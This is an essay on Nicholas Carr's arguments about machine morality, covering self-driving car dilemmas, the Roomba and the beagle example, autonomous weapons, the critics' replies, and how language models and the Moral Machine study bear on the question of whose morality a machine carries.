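# Nicholas Carr on machine ethics, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons

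## Who Nicholas Carr is and how he came to write about robot morality

Nicholas Carr is an American writer on technology and culture who argues in his books that computers change the people who use them, often for the worse. In 2003, as executive editor of the Harvard Business Review, he published "IT Doesn't Matter", and Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Robot at the Gate* (2014) traces his case for a more thoughtful use of computers to that article. He brought that case to general readers in a 2008 Atlantic cover story, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", which he expanded into *The Shallows* (2010), a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. He later wrote *The Glass Cage* (2014), about automation, and *Superbloom* (2025), about communication. He kept a blog, Rough Type, for years and now writes a newsletter, New Cartographies.

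Robot morality takes up a small part of Carr's writing: one chapter of *The Glass Cage*, a few blog posts and some interviews. In *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of the book, Selinger and Sadowski (2014) called Carr a philosopher of technology and thought "technology critic" too modest a label. Carr had already declined the title in 2012, when a reader complained about philosophers who know nothing about software. He replied, in the comments under *Moral code* on his blog Rough Type, that he was not a philosopher and was happy to be educated. He is not an engineer either. He offers no method for building a moral robot and mostly asks questions of the people who want to build one.

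### The argument of *The Glass Cage*

Carr uses "automation" to mean handing to computers and software the things that people used to do themselves. He argues that people hand over too much, too readily, because the benefits are easy to see and the costs are not. A company can calculate the wages it saves or the hours it gains, but nobody can measure the slow loss of a skill or the feeling of no longer directing one's own life.

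Carr's argument also draws on psychology. In the 1980s Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre gave pagers to a hundred workers at five businesses around Chicago. The pagers beeped at seven random moments a day for a week, and each time the workers wrote down what they were doing and how they felt. They were happier and more fulfilled at work than in their free time, but while at work they wished they were doing something else. Carr concludes that people are bad at predicting what will satisfy them, and so overvalue anything that promises to spare them effort. A week of reports from a hundred people in one city is limited evidence for a claim about everyone, though Carr also cites later work by Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson on "miswanting", or desiring things that do not make us happy.

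His best evidence comes from aviation. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because crash investigations and cockpit studies suggested that pilots had grown too dependent on the autopilot. Four years earlier, an Air France jet flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its autopilot when ice caked the air-speed sensors. The first officer pulled back on the stick while the stall warnings sounded, and all 228 people on board died. Selinger and Sadowski pick out the two failures of attention that Carr finds in such cases. In automation complacency, people's attention drifts because a machine seems certain to work. Automation bias is the tendency to trust the screen over other evidence, including one's own eyes. Both tend to get worse as the machine gets more reliable.

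Carr objects to what happens to the pilot when flying is automated. His argument doesn't depend on automation making flying more dangerous overall, and he doesn't claim that it does. Rosen notes in *Automation for the People* that Carr readily concedes that air disasters have become rarer.

Chapter 8, "Your Inner Drone", follows the chapters on lost skill and attention and discusses the loss of moral choice. Rosen quotes its central claim: "It's impossible to automate complex human activities without also automating moral choices." Carr's most ordinary example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which sucks up a cricket that some owners would have carried outside.

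The chapter shares with the rest of the book the idea that people give something up without noticing, but otherwise it covers new ground. When a pilot loses the skill of flying by hand, the loss is the pilot's own, even if passengers may later be harmed by it. When a car's software decides whom to endanger, the person most affected may be a child on the road who never delegated anything.

As a remedy for lost skill, Carr recommends "human-centered automation", meaning software that keeps the person busy with the task. He told the novelist Jenny Shank, in *Nicholas Carr Glass Cage automation will hurt society in long run* (2014), that a radiologist, for example, should study a scan alone before seeing the software's suggestions. That works because a scan can wait a few minutes. When a car has only a fraction of a second to react, there is no time to ask the passenger, so keeping people engaged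 does not settle what the car should do.

### Machine ethics, autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave morally, as distinct from the ethics of how people use them. One example is a small humanoid robot that Michael and Susan Anderson put to work in 2010. Its only task was to make sure that elderly people living at home took their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot can keep reminding the patient, choose when to do so, or accept the refusal, as the Andersons explained in Scientific American. Even this small choice involves a conflict between the patient's health and the patient's right to decide. According to Discover, ethicists give the software examples of good behaviour, from which it derives a general principle for the robot to follow.

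An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone would count if it searched an area, classed a truck as hostile and fired on it without a person having picked out that truck. A remotely piloted drone does not count, because an operator chooses the target. Older documents often call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous robots".

A weapon system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each use of force. A drone operator who watches the video and orders each missile launch is in the loop. In its 2009 long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, which *Mors Ex Machina* quotes, the US Air Force already foresaw people "monitoring the execution of decisions" that they no longer made themselves.

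### What Carr said, and when

Carr came to the subject through weapons. His first post on it, *The artificial morality of the robot warrior*, appeared on Rough Type in February 2009, and another blog, The Modular Man (2009), reprinted its opening on 23 February. Most of the post summarises *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy on how programmers might give combat robots an "artificial morality", and Carr adds some questions of his own about ethics and emotion. He also quotes a passage in which Lin and colleagues observe that engineers have no clear specification for moral behaviour, and no single answer to the question of whose morality to build in. Carr did not comment on this in 2009, but within four years it had become his main question.

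Carr came to the subject of self-driving cars in November 2012 through a short New Yorker essay by Gary Marcus, a psychology professor at New York University. The essay was about Google's driverless car, and in it Marcus predicted that machines would soon need some system of ethics. The reasoning is that machines that move among people will sooner or later face a situation in which every available action harms someone (a forced-choice dilemma), and the software will have to take one of them.

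In *Moral code*, Carr discussed the essay and illustrated the problem with a scenario. A Google car is crossing a bridge at 50 miles an hour when a scuffle pushes three schoolchildren into its path. The car can either swerve off the bridge, perhaps killing its passenger, or run the children over. Carr was also responding to a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which the reporter Spencer Ackerman had written about the day before. Carr expected the military to be the first to struggle seriously with the problem.

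The journalist John Pavlus, replying in MIT Technology Review, did not think Marcus had found the right problem. Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction* reproduces the passage. Pavlus argued that intelligent cars would raise practical issues of product and interface design, within the usual limits of politics and economics, and that designers, lawyers and consumers, rather than philosophers, would decide what passes for a moral machine. Carr came to a similar forecast, but he thought this would be a bad outcome, while Pavlus said only that it would happen "for better or worse".

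*The Glass Cage* appeared in 2014. In an interview around that time, Carr told Shank that once robots act freely in the world, they will face "hard choices that can't be resolved through statistical models". He extended this argument from household machines such as vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers to self-driving cars, drones and battlefield robots. He made the same complaint to the Guardian, in an article excerpted in Afflictor's *We Now Cede Even Moral Choices To Our Technology*.

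In *The medium is the morality*, a later Rough Type post that seems to date from about 2015, Carr worries instead that people take their morals from machines. He writes that town clocks led people to value punctuality and thrift with time, and that computer networks now lead them to feel that it is good to be connected and faintly shameful not to be. He also objects to software that promises to nudge its users towards good conduct, because it does their moral thinking for them. His claim is about machines' influence on character, so it could be true even if every self-driving car behaved impeccably.

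Carr gave his fullest statement on who decides a machine's morality in a May 2016 interview with Deutsche Welle, *In The Glass Cage* (Abbany, 2016). He asked "whose morality goes into the machine": the programmer's, the carmaker's or the insurance company's? He said that if the public declines to think about the question, lawyers and accountants will settle it. He also feared that people who get used to letting a lawnmower run over a frog, because stopping is a nuisance, would eventually carry that habit over to automated soldiers.

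Throughout these years Carr had little patience with the fear that machines will outwit humanity. In a 2014 blog post quoted in The New Atlantis, he wrote that talk of artificial intelligence as the greatest threat to human existence left him "yawning". Two years later he told Abbany that such warnings, from people like Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, make it easier to avoid the complex issues already at hand. He worried instead about mindless machines acting alone. His example in Edge's *A Crisis of Control* is Knight Capital, a Wall Street firm that switched on a new automated trading program on 1 August 2012, which made billions of dollars' worth of mistaken trades. Carr may well have underrated what artificial intelligence would become, but that would not undermine his argument about moral choice, which doesn't depend on clever machines and can begin with a vacuum cleaner.

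Carr does not appear to have returned to robot morality at any length since 2016. The blogger Jim Nielsen has collected extracts from New Cartographies that run into 2026. They deal with social media, education, art and generative AI, and none discusses self-driving cars or autonomous weapons. The closest is a post on Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. Carr reads it as a fable about people, who are now stripping the world of resources to build AI. Another post quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. Carr says in the same extracts that his three books on the spread of industrial values into private life deal in turn with thinking, doing and communicating. *Superbloom* is the one on communicating, though it may mention robots in passing. His case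 therefore rests on what he wrote and said between 2009 and 2016, before driverless taxis were common in any city.

### Where Carr and his critics part

Much of the later dispute had already appeared in the comments under *Moral code*, where several programmers objected to the post and Carr replied. They disagreed about three things.

Carr told his readers that the trouble with programming moral judgment is that two moral people can choose differently in the same situation and both defend the choice, so whoever writes the program has to take a side. He did not attribute the problem to wicked programmers or slow computers. Machine ethicists such as the Andersons are more hopeful that programs can make moral judgments, at least in narrow tasks where experts can supply agreed examples.

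A more recent objection is that Carr misunderstands how the software works. Love of All Wisdom's *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026) relays the philosopher John Basl's point that a car meets too many situations, even in normal driving, for anyone to write an if-then rule for each, so its decisions have to come from a system that does not work by such rules. If so, no line of code says "swerve" or "do not swerve". This weakens the image of a programmer writing a conscience, but it has less effect on the question of whose judgment the car carries, because people still choose what the system learns from and what counts as success.

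One reader told Carr that the bridge case is rare, because in most emergencies braking hard protects both the passenger and the pedestrian. Another, Seth Finkelstein, pointed out that engineers have long made decisions of this sort, such as when they set the force of an airbag knowing that airbags sometimes injure or kill. Carr replied that a rare dilemma still has to be dealt with when it arises. He partly accepted the point about airbags, but said that older judgments of this kind generalised from averages, whereas an autonomous machine evaluates a particular situation and acts on it.

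The most serious disagreement is over whether machines should be allowed to kill. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has built a research programme on the idea that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do. Carr doubts it, though he asks more questions than he makes proposals in his posts on weapons. Deciding whether programs can make moral judgments doesn't quite settle whether they should be allowed to kill. Someone who agrees with Carr that no program can settle a moral choice could still prefer the weapon that kills fewer civilians. It is also possible to think that programs will one day judge as well as people and still want a person to answer for every death.

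## Carr's argument that no program can settle a moral choice

Carr argues that any machine that acts on its own, whether a car or a lawnmower, will sooner or later get into a situation where the right thing to do is unclear and moral people will disagree. More data will improve the machine's forecast of what each action leads to, but a forecast doesn't rank the results. Somebody therefore has to program a moral ranking into the machine, and its owner may never find out who did.

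A program can still choose, for example by tossing a coin. But Carr claims that no program can choose neutrally, because any method of choosing favours some people's values over others'.

### What a beagle is worth

When a reader of Rough Type complained in 2012 that the bridge dilemma was too black and white, Carr offered a more ordinary case. A driverless car is taking its owner home in the dark when a dog runs out and freezes, too close for the car to brake in time. Swerving off the road would save the dog but cause thousands of dollars in damage to the car and perhaps break the owner's nose. Some drivers would swerve because they couldn't bear to hit a living thing. Others would not wreck a car for an animal, and some would freeze. Carr thought that none of them would be acting immorally "by their own lights". He then asked what a dog's life is worth to the car's designers.

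In the book, Carr changed the dog to a neighbour's beagle, made the road icy and added odds. According to *The Glass Cage* (2019), Study Leadership's summary of the book, braking hard gives the beagle a 53 percent chance of survival, with an 18 percent chance of damage to the car and a 4 percent chance of injury to the passenger. Carr asks how software is supposed to turn those numbers into a decision.

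The usual way is to put a price on each outcome, multiply it by its probability and compare the totals. Carr gives no prices, so the ones here are only illustrations: $5,000 for damage to the car and $50,000 for an injury. Assume also that the dog dies if the car doesn't brake, and that not braking carries no risk to the car or passenger. If D is the value of the dog's life, braking is right when

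0.53 × D > (0.18 × $5,000) + (0.04 × $50,000) = $2,900

which means that D must be more than about $5,470.

The arithmetic is easy, but it can't supply D, the dog's value. An insurer might use the price of another beagle, which the neighbour would find absurd. The other prices matter just as much. If an injury counts for $10,000, the dog has to be worth only about $2,450, but if it counts for $500,000, the figure rises to about $39,400. Better sensors could correct the 53 percent, but no sensor can measure how much a broken nose matters compared with a dead dog. Even adding the harms together is a moral choice, since some people think that no animal's life justifies any risk to a person and would reject the whole calculation.

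A carmaker could let owners enter their own value for D. The values would then at least be the owner's, but the neighbour would have no say, and neither would a child who ran out instead.

Carr put his case more strongly than he needed to. He wrote that the moral choice "ultimately rests on a subjective judgment", which many philosophers would deny because they think moral questions have right answers. His argument holds even if they are right. An engineer who has to finish a car next year can't wait for philosophers to settle those answers, so the car's program will still depend on the engineer's own best guess.

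Scott Wilson, another reader of the blog, raised a more serious problem by asking why a driver's snap decision should be any more moral than one a programmer had thought over beforehand. Wilson pointed out that nobody gets to choose whose judgment controls a car now, and it may be a saint's or a sadist's. Carr didn't answer Wilson's question, but fairly asked in return whether Wilson's car would hit the children or go off the bridge, and who should do the programming if Wilson wouldn't.

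Wilson is right that drivers have always faced this ambiguity. Automation changes how often one decision gets repeated, because cars with the same software will tend to do the same thing when they meet a dog, while human drivers will do different things. This makes Carr's question of who chose more important. It also gives the machine an advantage, because a company that finds it has chosen badly can correct every car at once.

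### The Roomba and not wanting to know

Carr thinks that people avoid asking whose values a machine follows because the machine is convenient. In the cricket passage from his book, he writes that the Roomba "makes no distinction between a dust bunny and an insect", and that people who set it loose on a carpet give it the power to make moral choices for them. The same problem arises outdoors with the lawnmower and the frog. He told Shank that we ignore these grey areas so that we can enjoy the convenience without feeling guilty. He told Abbany that people may also decide they would rather not think about programming morality because it is so difficult.

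One of Carr's readers replied that this is just delegation and has nothing to do with technology. A hired housekeeper may vacuum up the cricket too, and a taxi driver may hit a cat because swerving is dangerous. But the housekeeper can see the cricket and decide to spare it, or the owner can ask for crickets to be spared. The Roomba cannot detect the cricket, and its makers may never have decided that crickets don't matter. "Automating a moral choice" is therefore a slightly misleading description, because a choice that somebody used to make is no longer made by anyone, unless we count the decision to switch the Roomba on.

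The two cases are weak evidence about human psychology. Carr cites no study of people who own robotic lawnmowers, and many Roomba owners presumably never cared about crickets before buying one. Indifference to crickets also gives little reason to expect that people would be indifferent to what a car does to a child.

### Asimov's law, rules and examples

Carr argues that the novelist Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics assumes a world far simpler than ours. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Carr grants that this sounds reassuring, and people new to machine ethics often suppose it solves the problem. But when every available action harms someone, as on the bridge, the law forbids all of them. In the beagle's case it gives a crude answer. Braking carries a small risk to a human being and the dog is not human, so on a strict reading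 the car must not brake, however likely braking would be to save the dog.

Asimov knew that his laws of robotics could not settle every moral choice. Finkelstein reminded Carr in 2012 that the robot stories are all about the complexities and ambiguities in the laws. According to a review of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2008) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Asimov designed the laws to generate stories rather than moral decisions.

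Wallach and Allen divide the serious attempts into two main kinds. In a top-down approach, programmers write a moral theory or a set of rules into the machine. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe a very simple utilitarian car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it can't avoid a crash, swerves into the lane with fewer. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from cases, much as image software learns to recognise cats. Experts or members of the public judge many situations, and developers train a neural network on their verdicts. Other systems combine the two approaches. The Andersons, whose robot reminded patients to take their medicine, used both a list of duties and learning from experts' judgments.

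Carr's question applies to both approaches, because somebody has to pick the theory or the people whose verdicts the network learns from. The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011) made the point about learning a year before Carr's post on the bridge. It argues that if machines learn their morality from programmers, they will inherit the moral confusion and disagreement that made the problem hard.

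Wallach and Allen share some of Carr's doubts. They concluded that top-down theories are "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions", and they doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws. Their reviewer thought they had given up too early. The computer scientists Pereira and Saptawijaya had taken a set of moral dilemmas on which people from very different backgrounds mostly agree. They found that the shared answers fitted the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a side effect more leniently than harm as a means. They then wrote the doctrine as a logic program, which can produce explanations of its choices that people can follow. This is good evidence that some moral judgments can be programmed without taking sides in an ongoing dispute, but Carr's cases are ones on which people disagree.

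Wallach and Allen propose "functional morality" in place of a complete theory. A machine has it if it monitors its own behaviour and adjusts it in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect. The machine doesn't need to be conscious or to have a final answer to any moral question. They reply to sceptics that a machine with partial moral sensitivity is better than a machine with none, and this seems right. A Roomba that could detect crickets would be better for anyone who cares about crickets, even if its designers never worked out what a cricket is worth. But the designers would still have decided to detect crickets and not ants. An owner who knew that the machine had some morals might also pay less attention to what it did, showing the same complacency that Carr had described in pilots.

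### Should anyone build moral machines?

Carr had written in 2012 that nobody really knows what a conscience is, but that somebody would have to program one anyway. The writer L. M. Sacasas objected to the word "conscience" in The Frailest Thing's *The Conscience of a Machine*. Sacasas argued that the word is a metaphor, since such a machine will do what its programmers make it do. A person who kills someone in an accident has to live with it, but the machine will feel no guilt, and nobody can hold it to account in a way that would satisfy anyone.

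Sacasas worried less about the machines than about the metaphor. After calling computer storage "memory", people now tend to think of human memory as storage. They might similarly come to think of conscience as a procedure for picking an option, and of guilt and pity as faults in that procedure. This objection goes further than Carr's because it would stand even if everyone agreed on what the car should do. It is also harder to test, and nobody has shown that talking about machine ethics makes people feel less guilt. One could also answer that a car that brakes sooner would help a victim's family more than a driver's remorse would.

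Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins make a practical case for the same scepticism in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They argue that engineers should make machines safe and leave moral reasoning out of them. For example, a lift door that might crush someone only needs a sensor. Almost any machine can hurt people, even a toaster, so the risk of harm is not enough reason to give a machine moral reasoning. They also doubt that people will agree on which ethical theory to program.

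Formosa and Ryan accept the point about the toaster, but they deny that safety is always enough. A robot that allocates scarce medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. When a patient refuses a pill, the Andersons' robot faces a conflict that safety alone can't settle. And a robot that is only safe won't pull anyone out of a river. As for moral disagreement, they note that people agree about a good deal, such as that killing for fun is wrong, and make decisions all the time without waiting for agreement. They conclude that disagreement affects how these machines should be built but is no reason not to build them.

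I would say Formosa and Ryan have the better of this exchange, except that good engineering can shrink the problem a great deal. A car that drove very slowly on icy roads would seldom have to choose between hitting a beagle and skidding. But somebody would have to decide how slowly it should go, and that means weighing the passenger's time against the dog's safety. The moral choice would remain, though it would come earlier and be easier to make calmly. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a machine's ethical settings, so their defence of moral machines does not resolve Carr's question.

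### Language models as a test

Carr made his argument before there were language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. These models are a harder test of his argument than a vacuum cleaner is. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, including most of what people have written about right and wrong. They then train the models further towards the behaviour they want, sometimes using written principles. This combines the bottom-up and top-down approaches on a scale that Wallach and Allen could not have tried.

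Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, and as more often correct. The study measured approval, and people can approve of bad advice that is well put. Still, it is strong evidence that software can handle moral questions in a way that ordinary people recognise as competent.

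In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave several models and a representative sample of Americans the same 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set a rule against the greater good, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than the people did. In a follow-up, most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers compared models with and without the later stage of training and concluded that this stage had probably introduced the biases.

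Those models are now old, and newer ones may not share the fault. But the finding complicates Carr's assumption that a machine's morality must be somebody's, such as the programmer's or the insurer's. Presumably nobody at these companies wanted a model whose moral advice depends on the wording of the question. Training can produce values that no one chose, and someone has to test the machine to uncover them, because asking "whose morality?" will not.

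The fullest public answer to Carr's question is the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude. It describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but Anthropic mostly favors good judgment over rules. The company doesn't commit to a moral theory. It uses words like "good" in their ordinary sense and admits that it may be wrong about ethics. On contested political questions, Anthropic asks Claude to present the different views fairly and, by default, to keep its opinions to itself.

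This deals with part of Carr's complaint. He feared that people would not even know who was making the decisions, and anyone can read this document and see that Anthropic made them. But publishing the decisions does not make them neutral. Preferring judgment to rules means taking a position in moral philosophy, and so does deciding which questions count as contested. Publication also does not guarantee that the model behaves as the text describes.

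Unlike the car, a chatbot asked about the beagle can set out both sides and ask how much the dog matters to the person. That is a sensible way to handle moral ambiguity, and it works because the person still makes the choice. But a model that acts on its own, as many now do, can't always stop to ask, and then it needs a value for D like any other machine. Language models have gone a long way towards showing that a machine can make moral judgments, but they have done much less to show whose judgments it should make.

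### Superintelligence as a distraction

Carr complained that warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, distract from these choices. In the 2014 post that The New Atlantis discusses, he also called the odds of computers deciding to take over the world, and then managing it, "exquisitely small". When the magazine's blogger suggested that this forecast covered only the near future, Carr replied that he was happy to extend it to the far future. In 2016 he told Abbany that machines more intelligent than people were unlikely any time soon, and noted that existing machines showed no inkling of consciousness. He thought the warnings did harm because some people dismiss them as alarmist and stop worrying about AI altogether, while others conclude that the machines will win anyway and see no point in worrying.

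Carr's forecast about capability looks poor in late 2026. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and serious researchers disagree about whether machines will match the best human experts in a few years or a few decades. This progress did not require a conscious machine, so consciousness was the wrong thing to watch for. No computer has tried to take over the world, and Carr may still be right that this is unlikely, but he based that view partly on the assumption that a machine would have to become "thoughtful" first.

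Carr has since become more cautious about predicting AI's future, though he is no more impressed by it. "No one knows how AI is going to play out," he said in Tech Policy Press' *How Technologies Divide Us*, where he compared the present excitement to the internet boom of the late 1990s. In a 2025 essay excerpted by Nielsen (2025) in *Against Compression*, he argues that AGI (artificial general intelligence) really stands for "artificial generalizing intelligence". It can find patterns and derive rules from them, he writes, but it lacks the kinds of thinking that free people from rules and patterns, such as imagination and contemplation.

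His claim about distraction is separate from the forecast and has a different problem. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence were asking "whose morality?" well before he was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, one of the first questions in the FAQ for *Creating Friendly AI* was "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?" The essay finds Yudkowsky's answer inadequate, because he wanted the machine to learn friendliness from its programmers but left open what qualified them to teach it. Still, he had not been distracted from the question. Anthropic wrote down its machine's values at length, and its founders also take the danger of superintelligence seriously.

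## Self-driving cars: whether the dilemmas are real and who decides them

Several programmers who read Carr's post in 2012 objected to the question of whether the car on the bridge should hit the three children or swerve, and never answered it. Dan Miller thought such cases were too rare to matter much.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose research led to the Roomba, later made the same objection more bluntly. He asks his readers how many times they have had to choose which group of people to drive into, and presumes that neither they nor their friends ever have. He therefore calls the dilemma "a made up question" that will have no practical effect on any car in the foreseeable future.

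Carr didn't think rarity excused a designer from deciding. He told another reader that some version of the bridge case "probably happens fairly often", but gave no figures. In NPR's *Hands-Free, Mind-Free* (2014), he gave a more ordinary example, asking whether a car should leave the road and hit a telephone pole to avoid a pedestrian. Ray Resendes of Virginia Tech's transportation institute agreed that this was a serious problem. Resendes said drivers often steer to avoid a rear-end collision and instead hit a pedestrian or crash head-on, which is worse.

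Brooks's test also relies on one driver's memory, which is a small sample. Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A typical American driver, covering roughly 13,000 miles a year, would need about 20,000 years to go that far. The fleet may well face a dilemma that none of Brooks's readers has faced, so Carr is right that its designers can't ignore it. But it could still deserve much less of their time than making the cars spot the children sooner.

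### What the considered rule would be

Scott Wilson preferred a considered rule to a driver's reflex but never said what the rule was. Wilson offered to do the programming after brushing up on BASIC and consulting the people who had studied the ethics of robots.

Christoph von Hugo, who was in charge of driverless car safety at Mercedes, did name a rule. He told Car and Driver that if you know you can save at least one person, you should save that one: "Save the one in the car." In the bridge dilemma, a car following this rule would run over the children. Broussard (2019), in *The trolley problem*, complains that engineers who answer as von Hugo did don't think through the precedent they are setting.

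Daimler, the parent company, soon disowned the remark and said that neither programmers nor machines were entitled to weigh human lives. But a car programmed not to weigh lives still has to do something, and if it brakes in its lane, it hits the children too.

Carmakers also have a commercial reason to prefer von Hugo's rule. In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. But the same people wanted their own car to protect its passengers.

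### Airbags and averages

Seth Finkelstein's comparison of self-driving cars with airbags was harder for Carr to answer. Carr replied that airbags deal with averages, while self-driving cars deal with particular situations. Wilson called this "a distinction without a difference", because an airbag's sensors also evaluate a particular crash as it happens.

Wilson was right, at least about the distinction as Carr drew it. A car's code is also a general policy. Its developers decide, months or years in advance, what the car will do in every situation that looks to its sensors like three children on a bridge, rather than deciding about three particular children.

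Designing for the average person can also harm particular groups of people. American rules once required airbags strong enough to hold back an average-sized man who wasn't wearing a seat belt. In the 1990s some of these airbags killed children and small women in minor crashes, and regulators then allowed weaker ones. Using an average-sized man as the test case did a lot to determine who would be killed, even though nobody had picked the victims.

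It would be better to base Carr's distinction on whether the machine can tell people apart. The early airbag responded to how violently the car slowed down, whoever was in the seat, so its engineers never had to decide whether it should treat a child differently from an adult. A car with cameras and lasers can often tell the two apart, and its developers have to decide whether it should act on the difference.

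### Speed and caution

A reader called Chet denied that the car on the bridge faces a split-second choice. He argued that even a cheap processor runs millions of cycles a second, so the car can start braking as soon as the children start to fall. He compared the car to a train driver who hears over the radio that a station wagon is stuck on a crossing three miles ahead.

But a fast processor doesn't shorten the distance that a car needs to stop, which is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. On a dry road, hard braking takes off roughly 23 feet per second every second. From 50 miles an hour, or 73.3 feet per second, the stopping distance is

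73.3² ÷ (2 × 23) ≈ 117 feet

Suppose the children land 60 feet ahead. A driver who takes a second and a half to react hits them at the full 50 miles an hour. A computer-driven car that brakes instantly still hits them at about 35. If that car had been doing 35, it would have stopped just short of them and there would have been no dilemma. On a bridge a mile long, the lower speed adds about half a minute to the trip.

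This is the engineers' best reply to Carr: by the time the children land in the road, the car's earlier speed has settled most of what can happen. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids are among those who look earlier for the moral issue. As Indira Ganesh puts their point in *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?*, it arises long before the trolley reaches the track. (The trolley belongs to a much older thought experiment, in which a driver without brakes can steer away from five workmen only by killing one.)

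Brooks wants engineers to concentrate on making cars safe and on the many odd things cars have to recognise on real roads. He thinks there is nothing sensible to say yet about machine morality. Yet the same post raises small moral questions. On the narrow streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, people walk in the road when snow blocks the sidewalk. A driverless car could pass them, as human drivers do, or follow slowly behind. Someone also has to decide how long it waits at a stop sign while a parent and child stand chatting at the corner. Brooks treats these as social problems, but whoever sets how long the car waits is dividing risk and delay between the people on foot and everyone stuck behind the car.

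Some engineers have tried to make that division explicit. In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a planning algorithm that estimates the risk to each road user from every path the car could take. It weighs the total risk against other principles, such as protecting whoever is worst off. When the car overtakes a cyclist as a truck comes the other way, its position in the lane shifts risk between the cyclist and its own passenger. This is a much more realistic example of a car's ethical choices than the bridge dilemma, but someone still has to decide how much weight each principle gets.

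The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car fits the engineers' account. In March 2018 an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but that its software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. No one at Uber had to choose between Herzberg and anyone else, but the company had made a trade-off when it programmed a one-second delay before hard braking so that false alarms wouldn't keep stopping the car.

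### Lawyers, accountants and trains

Finkelstein thought Carr's question of whose morality goes into the machine had an easy answer. Society would settle it "exactly how it's done RIGHT NOW", through a political fight involving profit, lawsuits, regulators and public scandals, in which programmers are the least important people. A reader called Mark thought chief executives would decide and programmers who disagreed could only quit. Carr replied, "I think you're onto something there."

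Carr's 2016 warning to Abbany about lawyers and accountants brought his view even closer to Finkelstein's. By then they largely agreed about who would decide but differed over how much to worry. Carr expected lawyers to take over if the public refused to think about the question. But he separated the public's thinking from the lawyers' decisions too sharply, since lawsuits and scandals are partly how the public makes itself heard. American airbags, for example, got weaker after a public outcry.

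In *The Glass Cage*, Carr had also asked whether the owner, the manufacturer or the programmers would be liable for a driverless crash. After Herzberg's death, Arizona prosecutors instead charged the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road. Ganesh (2021), in *The ethical apparatus*, finds that in real crashes generally, talk of ethical machines gives way to ordinary accident law, which holds the human operator liable. It is much harder to hold an operator liable when no one is at the wheel.

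Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, made a more hostile political criticism in *Taming Tech Criticism*, his review of Carr's book in The Baffler. He accused Carr of comparing self-driving cars with ordinary cars as if there were no other way to travel, and wondered whether Carr had heard of Denmark, which has excellent public transport. He counted the morality of the Roomba among the "non-problems that fascinate pedantic academics". He also found Carr's remedy contradictory, because there is little point in asking technology companies' designers to be more humane if the companies care only about money, as Carr repeatedly suggests.

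Morozov raised public transport in reply to Carr's worry about lost driving skills, but it is a better reply to the bridge dilemma. Brooks notes that America's few driverless train systems run on tracks entirely separate from cars and pedestrians. Such a train will hardly ever meet a child, so a city that builds a metro avoids some dilemmas without having to resolve them, though it still needs an answer for the cars that remain.

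In *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*, Carr agreed that writing about technology could use more politics, including radical politics. But he accused Morozov of recognising only one kind of politics, and of assuming that any attention to personal experience is attention taken from politics. This reply is a good defence of a book about what it is like to fly a plane through a computer. It is a weaker defence of Carr's argument about moral choice, where the passenger's experience matters less than who sets the rule. Who sets the rule is a political question, and Carr never says how the public should go about answering it.

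### Forty million answers and a German law

One way to decide what a car should do in these dilemmas is to ask the public. In 2016 researchers at MIT put a game called the Moral Machine online. Each player saw thirteen scenarios in which a driverless car was about to kill one of two groups, and chose which group to spare. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, species, social status and whether they were crossing legally. Because the game varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected players' choices.

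In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in Nature, based on about 40 million decisions made in 233 countries and territories. Players mostly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by region. Players in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia cared less about sparing the young, and those in a group that included much of Latin America had a much weaker preference for people over pets such as Carr's beagle.

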